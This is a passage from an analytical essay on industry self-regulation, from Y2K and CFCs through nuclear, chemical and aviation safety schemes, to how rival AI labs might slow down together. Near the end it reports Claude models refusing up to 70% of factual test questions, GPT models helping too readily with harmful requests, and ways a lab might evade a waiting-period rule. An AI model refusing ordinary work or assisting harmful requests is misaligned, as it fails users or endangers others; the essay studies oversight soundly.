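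Koskinen believed that the Act led companies to share more information. But he had campaigned for it, and we can't compare what companies shared with what they would have shared without it. The carmakers had compiled and published their suppliers' answers by early September, six weeks before the Act became law, so some industries evidently managed to cooperate under the old rules. The Act probably helped most where lawyers were more cautious or companies had more to lose from an admission.

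### What the repairs cost

Nobody knows how much was spent in total on fixing the year 2000 bug. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion, and the White House budget office put the federal government's part at $8.34 billion. Private estimates for the US were higher. International Data Corporation, a market research company, estimated $134 billion, and Gartner estimated $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates range from International Data Corporation's $320 billion to a Newsweek journalist's $500 billion.

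Forecasts had been even higher. Gartner had expected $600 billion worldwide, and the software researcher Capers Jones more than $1.6 trillion, though his figure included over $300 billion for lawsuits and damages. Individual companies, however, underestimated their own costs. AT&T's estimate rose from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million.

The figures differ partly because organisations counted different things. A company that replaced an old computer in 1998 might have bought a new one in 2001 anyway, and could count all, some or none of the price as year 2000 spending. The Senate committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) also found that companies had taken much of the money from their existing technology budgets. The extra cost was therefore lower than the totals.

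### Whether the money was wasted

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people immediately began to argue that the danger had been imaginary. Their best evidence was that Italy, Spain and Russia had no serious disruption, although most analysts agreed that these countries had spent less per person than the United States. A director of a leading French bank had dismissed the problem as an Anglo-American conspiracy to distract people from the new European currency. The Senate committee admitted that it had expected more failures in other countries.

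Defenders of the spending replied that these countries depended less on computers and had simpler, less connected systems. Countries that started late could also use diagnostic tools and experience that others had paid for. Multinational companies repaired their own foreign plants and pushed the countries around them to prepare. Many organisations had set back their clocks or had staff ready to work by hand. These replies are a convincing criticism of the comparison, because a country's own spending measures only part of the repair work it benefited from. But the point about late starters also supports the critics. If a country could begin in 1999 and repair its systems quickly with borrowed tools, some of the early, expensive work may have been unnecessary, although somebody had to develop the tools.

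There were also more failures than most people noticed. An American spy satellite system went down, wind-shear alarms failed at several airports, and $50 million in payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme, arrived a day late because of a fault at a bank. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the official international centre, even though reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Bennett told the Senate that many organisations abroad had been too embarrassed to mention their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

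Better evidence comes from businesses that used the same software but did not all repair it. CyberCash, a payments company, had offered merchants a free update, and merchants who had not installed it charged some customers twice. Retailers who had not updated another payment program, ICVerify, could not settle the day's card transactions, and a small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an update was locked out of its accounts. The committee had not verified every case itself, but together the cases suggest that the fault was real and that repairs prevented failures. Some failures did little harm. A chocolate shop in New York whose systems failed completely, including the tills, was working again within three hours. For a business like that, fixing the systems after they failed might have been cheaper than repairing them in advance.

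The fear of faulty chips was greatly exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had reduced the estimate to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. In hindsight, the money spent replacing chips without the fault was wasted, but managers could not have known which chips were faulty until someone tested them.

The committee judged that the effort was justified, though it had been one of the effort's strongest advocates. That judgement is probably right for banks, power companies and other organisations whose failure would have spread, but much less certain for small firms with simple systems. The total was very likely more than the minimum needed, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing what the unrepaired systems would have done. Aidan Davison, an Australian environmental researcher, told Slate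 that anyone who avoids a problem has no evidence of having done so. When Koskinen took the job, he predicted that if all went well, everyone would ask what the fuss had been about.

### The ozone hypothesis and the industry's resistance

With the ozone layer, scientists could at least measure the damage as it happened. Manufacturers valued CFCs because they were not poisonous, did not burn and reacted with almost nothing. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in the journal Nature that this stability was the danger. Since nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a repeating cycle:

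Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then gives it up and can react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way before another reaction removes it. The loss matters because ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

In 1974 this was a hypothesis based on laboratory chemistry, and nobody had yet detected a loss of ozone. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest producer of CFCs, argued that governments should wait for better evidence. It also publicly promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that the gases were a hazard to health. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, when manufacturers already had cheap alternatives. Most European countries did much less, and other uses, such as refrigeration,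 foam and cleaning electronics, continued to grow. American producers and users formed an alliance in 1980 to oppose further rules. Around the same time, DuPont cut back its search for substitutes, as more regulation looked unlikely.

In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted such a large loss, and researchers still disagreed about its cause when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. Developing countries received ten extra years. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, so that manufacturers could not avoid the limits by moving to those countries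 and exporting back to members.

### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont changed its position in two steps, probably for different reasons. In September 1986 it came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs. New science can explain only part of this decision, because the evidence about the Antarctic ozone hole was still incomplete. DuPont also faced the prospect of stricter American rules that would not bind its European competitors, as had happened with spray cans. If rules were coming, international ones were better for the company.

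In early March 1988 DuPont's chief executive was still telling US senators that the science did not justify a rapid end to CFC production. On 15 March a large panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well, and that human-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The market for substitutes had hardly changed in those three weeks, so the timing strongly suggests that the evidence influenced the decision.

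Commercial interest still made the decision much easier. CFCs were a cheap commodity that brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. Substitutes would sell for considerably more, and few companies had the research staff to develop them. But DuPont knew this in 1980 and cut back its research anyway, because customers would not pay more for a new coolant while the old one remained cheap and legal. So the hope of selling substitutes explains the change only when combined with the expectation of a ban, which governments would not have agreed on without the evidence.

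The agreement became stricter as substitutes arrived. In 1990 governments decided to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. According to the scientific assessment that the United Nations published in January 2023, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

### Removing the penalty for acting first

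Suppose two companies each sell a refrigerator for $500 and make $20 on it, and a safer coolant adds $10 to the cost of each refrigerator. A company that switches alone must either give up half its profit or charge more than its rival. If a law makes both companies switch, both can charge about $510 without losing customers to each other. Their managers may have wanted to switch all along, and the law removes the competitive disadvantage of doing so. This is why a company that has resisted a rule on itself alone may support the same rule for everyone.

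The ozone case is a better test of this mechanism than the year 2000. A company that gave up CFCs alone bore the whole cost, while everybody on Earth shared the benefit. In contrast, fixing date bugs mostly protected the company that did it, so each company had a reason to act even if its rivals did nothing. But it was hard for a company to admit to a fault alone, because investors might sell its shares and customers might go to a competitor that had kept quiet. The SEC reduced that penalty by requiring every public company to make the same disclosures, though vague answers weakened the effect.

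Both hazards also had features that made collective action easier. According to Slate, Davison and his colleague John Phillimore think that governments handle a single event with a fixed end better than a long-running problem, and that the computer industry was used to replacing its products quickly. With CFCs, governments could deal with a few large producers, and the first ban covered the uses that were easiest to replace.

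Pressure on every competitor also has to reach the ones who cheat. The arrival of the year 2000 exposed many of them automatically, because unrepaired programs were likely to fail in front of their users. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China without needing permission to enter a factory.

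## How industries have inspected themselves after accidents

Someone has to go into a plant and watch people work to find hazards like a badly trained control-room crew, which can't be detected from a distance the way a banned gas can. After serious accidents, American nuclear operators sent expert teams into one another's plants, chemical companies signed a code and graded themselves on it, and airlines pooled their safety records. The nuclear and chemical industries ran their own schemes, while the airlines worked jointly with the government, and the results differed considerably.

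### How INPO inspects a nuclear plant

At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water that would have kept the core covered. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged, and nobody made sure the crew at Three Mile Island heard about the incident.

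US nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. A panel set up by President Jimmy Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Every company that runs a reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. During the inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO was inspecting 66 sites run by 26 utilities, Oil & Gas Journal reported. Inspectors visited each site every 24 months, and each inspection lasted five to six weeks.

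Each inspection team combines INPO's permanent staff with experienced people on loan from other operators. They watch crews at work, much as an embedded evaluator would in an AI lab. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describe the standard as excellence, not compliance with regulations. The industry helps write that standard, but INPO decides what it contains. After the inspection, the team briefs the company's chief executive and the plant's managers together, so the managers cannot soften the findings before the chief executive hears them.

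INPO rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but goes through them in a closed session at its annual conference, which every company attends. An executive whose plant has scored a 4 hears this in front of the heads of the other utilities, whose opinions the executive is likely to care about.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A poor rating therefore costs a company money even if it doesn't embarrass the executives.

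The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot close a plant, but the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plants itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO has reason to share its assessments only rarely, because operators would stop being candid with its inspectors if it passed on everything. But a stubborn company could ignore the inspectors if INPO never shared anything with the NRC.

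The case of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that peer pressure was not enough without the regulator. For several years INPO had criticised how the plant was run, with little response. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its complaints about senior management to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left within months.

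### Why operators let rivals in

The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives the best-known explanation of why the operators agreed to all this. As his title suggests, each operator's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country. Another meltdown anywhere might have led the public and the government to close every reactor, including the well-run ones. Federal law also made the operators financially dependent on one another, since all reactor owners must contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's insurance.

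Operators also found inspection by people who had run reactors easier to accept than more government inspection, which was the likely alternative. Letting one another inspect their plants carried little commercial risk. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, and state regulators set their prices, so a company in Ohio could not take customers from one in Pennsylvania by learning how the Pennsylvania company trained its crews.

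Rees interviewed well over a hundred people, and he portrays nuclear safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change. Interviews are a good way to learn why managers accepted the scheme, but they are less useful for measuring its effect. Many of the people who knew INPO best had helped to build it, and outsiders can't check their accounts because INPO's ratings are confidential.

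### Whether the plants became safer

The plants ran better. According to the US Energy Information Administration, American reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Automatic emergency shutdowns, which usually mean that equipment has failed or someone has made a mistake, fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. The NRC tightened its rules on training, emergency procedures and control-room design after the accident. Operators closed some of the weakest plants, learned to refuel faster, and in the late 1990s sold many reactors to companies that specialised in running them. More than two-thirds of the rise in output came in the 1990s, when INPO was over ten years old, so output is weaker evidence for its influence than the shutdowns are. High output is also a sign of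 reliability, which is not quite the same as safety. The biggest problem for researchers is that every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

By 2002, INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the Davis-Besse nuclear plant for more than two decades, but neither had caught severe corrosion in its reactor vessel. Workers found that year that leaking cooling water had eaten away nearly six inches of metal from the top of the vessel, leaving only about a quarter of an inch. Lochbaum (2017) argues that a breach could have caused a worse accident than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and their hurry to restart the reactor.

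INPO's founders drew lessons from an accident that everyone in the industry remembered, and regulators worried about what would happen as that memory faded. NEI Nuclear Notes (2011) reported that the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, warned nuclear executives against complacency that year. Automatic shutdowns and significant events had both increased in 2010, he pointed out, although a single year's increase could easily be chance.

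INPO probably made American plants safer. It gave operators a way to learn about one another's mistakes, which they had lacked before Three Mile Island, and the number of shutdowns fell while it was building up its inspections. However, nobody can quantify its share of the improvement.

### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident also hurt American chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's own polls found that most people could not tell one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

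In October 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but specified no amount, so a company could comply by replacing a toxic solvent or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

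Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently broke the code, but by 2000 it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

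Companies in a scheme like this are tempted to free ride, which means enjoying a shared benefit without paying for it. Suppose 100 companies share a reputation, and each could clean up its plants for $10 million. Each clean-up improves that reputation enough to earn the industry $20 million, split evenly among the companies. A company that cleans up alone spends $10 million and gets back $200,000. If all 100 clean up, each gets back $20 million for the same spending. They would all be better off than if none of them cleaned up, but each would earn more by doing nothing while the others clean up.

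Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses two related problems. In adverse selection, the worst companies are the keenest to join because membership makes them look like everybody else. In moral hazard, a company relaxes after joining because nobody can see how hard it is trying.

### What King and Lenox found

Andrew King and Michael Lenox checked whether this had happened by using a public register in which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987, before the code existed, to 1996. Membership rose from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large and owned roughly a third of the plants.

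Because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, King and Lenox weighted the pounds of each one by the size of spill that companies must report to the government. Companies must report a spill of arsenic at one pound and a spill of isopropyl alcohol at 5,000 pounds, so one pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then calculated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.

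Companies that joined were already dirtier than others in the same line of business, as adverse selection predicts. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so some joined because they had more to lose from a bad reputation.

After joining, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but company-level estimates suggest that, after 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox wondered whether the code had turned critics' attention to the companies outside it.

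The evidence that the code failed to speed up members' improvement is stronger than the evidence that it slowed their improvement down. King and Lenox ran a second test that compared each company mainly with its own record, which removes any fixed difference between members and non-members. The gap in relative improvement was then no longer statistically significant. However, most members had joined at the start and stayed, so the test had few changes in membership to draw on. Members may also have appeared to improve more slowly because they reported their releases more carefully or had made the easy improvements before 1990. The statistical models accounted for only a small part of the differences in how fast companies improved, since a factory's emissions often stay level for years and then drop when it installs new equipment.

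Responsible Care may still have given the companies what they wanted. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how much one chemical company's accident harmed the others. The harm increased after a major crisis and decreased after the industry set up Responsible Care. Together with the pollution results, this suggests that the code protected the industry's reputation more than the people living near its plants. Unlike a fishing quota, which helps the fleet only if it leaves fish in the sea, a trade association's code can protect a reputation by changing what people think.

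### Accidents, and what outside certification changed

The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. Members had more accidents than non-members in the raw figures, but membership was not random, so the comparison could mislead in either direction. The researchers therefore needed a factor that would push a company to join without affecting its accidents, and chose the share of its toxic releases that federal air-pollution rules already required it to cut. A company that had to make those cuts anyway could join at little extra cost.

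On that basis they estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was less than a quarter as large. The larger estimate assumes that air-pollution rules do not affect accidents, which they defended but could not prove. It is reasonable to believe that the code reduced members' accidents, but these estimates do not justify believing that it prevented two-thirds of them.

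In slides on the same research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain why a code might reduce accidents but not pollution. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance costs and fewer lawsuits, and a company can often prevent them by getting senior managers to pay attention. Cutting pollution usually takes expensive new equipment, and the government did not regulate many of the chemicals. The code worked best where complying was already close to a company's own interest. Chief executives also put pressure on laggards at quarterly regional meetings, a milder version of INPO's closed session.

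After years of criticism of self-assessment, the association changed the rules. In 2002 the industry told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. From 2005 every member needed certification from an outside auditor. King thought Responsible Care was now on a better course. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports his view that the more successful schemes often use third parties to check compliance, and credits his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

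Later studies have not supported this. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compares 821 plants before and after the change, from 1996 to 2010, and finds no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) finds no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a small benefit. But certification was supposed to supply what self-regulation had lacked, and a large effect would probably have appeared in at least one of the studies.

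The most likely reason is that the auditors checked companies' management systems. A company can have an impeccable system, with targets, committees and annual reviews, and still set itself easy targets. INPO's teams, by contrast, look at how well people run the reactor.

### How airlines ranked their dangers

In 1996 two airliners crashed in or near the United States within ten weeks, killing 340 people. The next year, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its goal was to cut the risk of death in commercial flying by 80% by 2007. Its members tried to work out which safety changes would save the most lives and then persuade everyone to make them, but unlike INPO, they did not grade companies.

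ALPA's *Safer Skies*, an account by the American pilots' union, describes how aviation safety work was divided between joint safety analysis teams and joint safety implementation teams. An analysis team studied the records of one type of accident, listed everything that might have prevented each crash, and scored each item by how much difference it would have made. An implementation team then judged whether the highest-scoring items were practical and affordable. Airlines therefore worked from a ranked list instead of reacting to whichever crash had been in the news.

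One common type of accident was controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground because they have lost track of where they are. A high priority was therefore equipment that compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain and warns the pilots in time to climb. The government's audit office, the GAO, judged in *Aviation Safety* (2000) that the problems chosen for commercial aviation had figured in more than three-quarters of recent fatal accidents.

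The FAA claims success in *Out Front on Airline Safety*, which reports an 83% fall in the risk of death between 1998 and 2008 and a new goal of cutting it by a further 50% by 2025. Airlines now also feed safety data into a shared system so analysts can look for trouble before it causes a crash. According to *CAST Safety Enhancements*, the partners have since moved this work into a new body, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team.

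The team cannot be credited with all of the 83% fall. The FAA was running other safety programmes and made terrain warning equipment compulsory on most airliners, and manufacturers were building better aircraft. Fatal crashes of large airliners are so rare that a single one can greatly change a year's figures, and because the team was formed after an exceptionally bad year, some improvement was likely anyway. The result also depends on what counts as an airliner. AVweb's *Some Say FAA Safety Goals Achieved* describes a newspaper's calculation that the risk of dying on a domestic flight had fallen to zero. The calculation left out two crashes of smaller aircraft that killed 33 people.

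The method can also miss new hazards. The auditors noted that the team worked mainly from past accidents in its first years. A record of past accidents would not have listed the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX before 2018.

### What separates a strong scheme from a weak one

People who study these schemes usually name five conditions for success. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | Aviation team | Evidence that it matters |
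|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Yes | Yes | Yes | One industry, followed over time |
| Expert inspectors | Yes | No | The regulator's | One case |
| Sanctions | Ratings, premiums, closure by the regulator | Expulsion, never used | Closer surveillance | Comparison of two schemes |
| A strong regulator | Yes | Not for many pollutants | Yes | Comparison of countries |
| Little direct competition | Yes, in 1979 | No | No | One case, and one against |

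Shared fate explains why companies start a scheme but not whether the scheme works, because the chemical companies shared a fate too. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or dangerous.

The evidence for using expert inspectors comes almost entirely from INPO's record. Experience with certification shows that using outside inspectors is not enough, but nobody has tested whether chemical companies would have done better with inspectors who knew how to run a chemical plant.

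King and Lenox argued for sanctions by contrasting Responsible Care with INPO. They hypothesised that penalties from "informed outsiders" may be necessary. Their caution was justified, because the two schemes also differed in the number of companies, the amount of competition and the kind of danger.

The best comparative evidence on the regulator's role comes from the oil industry. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling compared deaths on offshore rigs in American and European waters from 2004 to 2009. The American rate per hour worked was more than four times as high. Differences in the work or in reporting may explain part of the gap, but differences between companies can explain much less of it, because many of the same companies worked in both places. The commission attributed the gap to differences in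 safety culture and regulation. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, wanted any oil-industry version of INPO to supplement strong federal regulation rather than replace it.

The same inquiry suggests a sixth condition, that the body setting the standards should not also lobby for the industry. The American Petroleum Institute did both, and industry representatives told the commission that the institute's safety standards had fallen to the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost any operator could meet. The government then copied many of those standards into its regulations. The association behind Responsible Care had also begun as a defence against regulation. INPO leaves lobbying to others. This separation matters for any industry body, including the Frontier Model Forum, which AI labs founded, although the evidence for it is a few cases rather than a systematic comparison.

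The last condition, that the companies should not compete directly, is the most doubtful. The lack of competition helped INPO at the start, but INPO survived and the reactors' output stayed high when several states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s. Airlines also pooled their records despite competing fiercely. They compete on fares and routes, so an airline loses nothing by warning its rivals about a dangerous approach to a runway. Sharing is much harder when the knowledge that makes a product safer would also help a rival build a better one.

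## How rival labs could slow down together

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that pausing alone in September had hurt its competitive position. They added that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. If the labs slowed down together, none would fall behind, but each would have to trust the others to keep their word.

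### Why each lab races

Two hypothetical labs, A and B, are equally capable. Each must either wait for safety research to catch up or race ahead with its next model. The scores below are invented, and each combines a lab's profit and safety into one number.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

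If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by waiting. The same is true for B, so each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait doesn't help, because each lab would still gain by breaking it.

Now suppose that a lab that races while the other waits pays a penalty, such as a fine or a lost government contract, which cuts its 4 to 2. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will wait. A can then expect:

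Waiting: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

Racing: 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

With the penalty in place, waiting is better for A when 3p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is above one half. A will therefore wait if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Verification raises p, because A can check what B is doing instead of relying on its word. It also makes the penalty more certain. If B's cheating had only a one-in-two chance of being detected, B's expected score for cheating on a lab that waits would be 3, the same as for waiting, so B would lose nothing by cheating.

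The penalty in this example applies only to a lab that takes advantage of a rival's restraint. A government could instead penalise racing regardless of what the rival does. Two racing labs would then get −1 each, racing would be worth 3p − 1 to A, and A would do better by waiting even if it did not trust B at all. This is the main advantage of a law over a private agreement.

Trust is also harder to establish among more labs. Suppose there are five, and waiting benefits each one only if they all wait. If each of lab A's four rivals is 80% likely to wait, independently of the others, the chance that all four will wait is only 41%.

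People who disagree about slowing down often disagree about the scores. A lab that expected the race to end in disaster for the winner too would score racing below 3 and wait even without a penalty. Real labs also face the choice many times, so one can take a small step, like Anthropic's six-week delay, and see whether the others respond.

### What the labs have agreed so far

In November 2025 OpenAI wanted frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles and on ways to reduce the pressure to race (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). By June 2026 it supported slowing frontier development when necessary (The Decoder, *openai says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*). That month Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing development, loosely modelled on treaties limiting nuclear missiles, though Scientific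 American said the company gave few specifics.

The labs' joint body is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and fund some safety research. This makes rivals slightly better informed, but the Forum cannot fine a member or block the release of its model.

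In July 2026, staff put pressure on their employers with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, and treats the letter as a forerunner of OpenAI's later proposals. The letter committed none of the companies to anything, but it showed each lab's managers that many of their rivals' employees were worried too, which is a modest reason to raise p.

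On 29 September President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term for AI far more capable than people. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of the reported terms limits how fast a lab may improve its models. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. Its signatories include xAI, which never joined the Forum. Altman has argued that discussing a common measure of capability would further the Accord's goals.

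California, for example, legally requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not make them wait for one another. The federal approach is voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, labs can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day period, which the White House shelved after lobbying from Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to AI Central's *Free to Build*.

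### Letting outsiders and rivals check

Embedded evaluators are the most promising way to raise p. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that they verify whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who work alongside staff in some banks. Anthropic committed to the idea at once, and OpenAI followed.

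Bank supervisors have powers that AI evaluators lack. The law entitles them to see a bank's records, and their government agency can order the bank to change. The evaluator METR enters a lab by invitation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI could redact what it published about them. But supervisors may not use their powers in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023.

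For a joint slowdown, evaluators must share their findings with the other labs, because a lab can't be confident that a rival has slowed down just because an evaluator has seen the rival's training schedule. An evaluator with access to two labs could tell each a few simple facts about the other, such as when a training run began, without revealing how either trains its models. METR has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could do this if both agreed.

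In the summer of 2025 the two companies also ran their own alignment tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models made fewer false statements than its own on some factual tests, partly because they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. Each company learned things about its own models that its staff might have missed or played down. But the exercise covered only models already on sale, and the hazards of 2026 arose in models that customers had never used.

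### Project Glasswing

The largest joint safety effort of 2026, Project Glasswing, aimed to repair software. In April, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It instead offered the model to companies that could use it to find flaws in important software before attackers did.

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. The partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

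Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, had gone undetected even though automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. The maintainers fixed both. Mozilla tried the model on its Firefox browser and reported fixing 271 flaws in a single release.

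Critics doubted the larger claim. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched at the launch, so Anthropic could not safely describe them and outsiders could not check them. Human experts had reviewed only 198 of the model's reports, though they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of those. AISLE, a security company, gave small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and the models detected many of them. This is weak evidence against the claim that only Mythos could do the work, because AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, while Mythos had to search whole programs. AISLE also sells a competing service. The repairs are much better evidence than the headline total, since the maintainers had no reason to fix flaws that did not exist.

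Glasswing suggests that competitors can organise quickly around a shared danger. Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI models, joined a project built on a rival's model, though OpenAI was not a launch partner and offered security specialists its own model a week later. But nobody in the project had to give up a lead, and each partner gained safer software of its own. Joining was therefore in each partner's interest whatever the others did, as fixing date bugs was for companies in 1999.

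### Amodei's five principles

The second part of Amodei's essay, published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, asks for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) summarises the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess a frontier model when it starts training it and when it starts using it internally, as well as before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
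2. **Testing and audits.** A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models. The authorities could block a release, or stop training and internal use, if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A waiting period.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. The agency could extend the wait.
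5. **Pacing.** At set levels of capability, the authorities could block any model whose safety and security had not kept up.

The waiting period is the most novel of these, and probably the easiest to check. An evaluator could compare the date training ended with records of how the model was used afterwards. A lab might still evade the rule by using unfinished versions of the model during training, or by making many improvements, each too small to make the model "much more capable". The law would have to define when training ends and what "much more capable" means.

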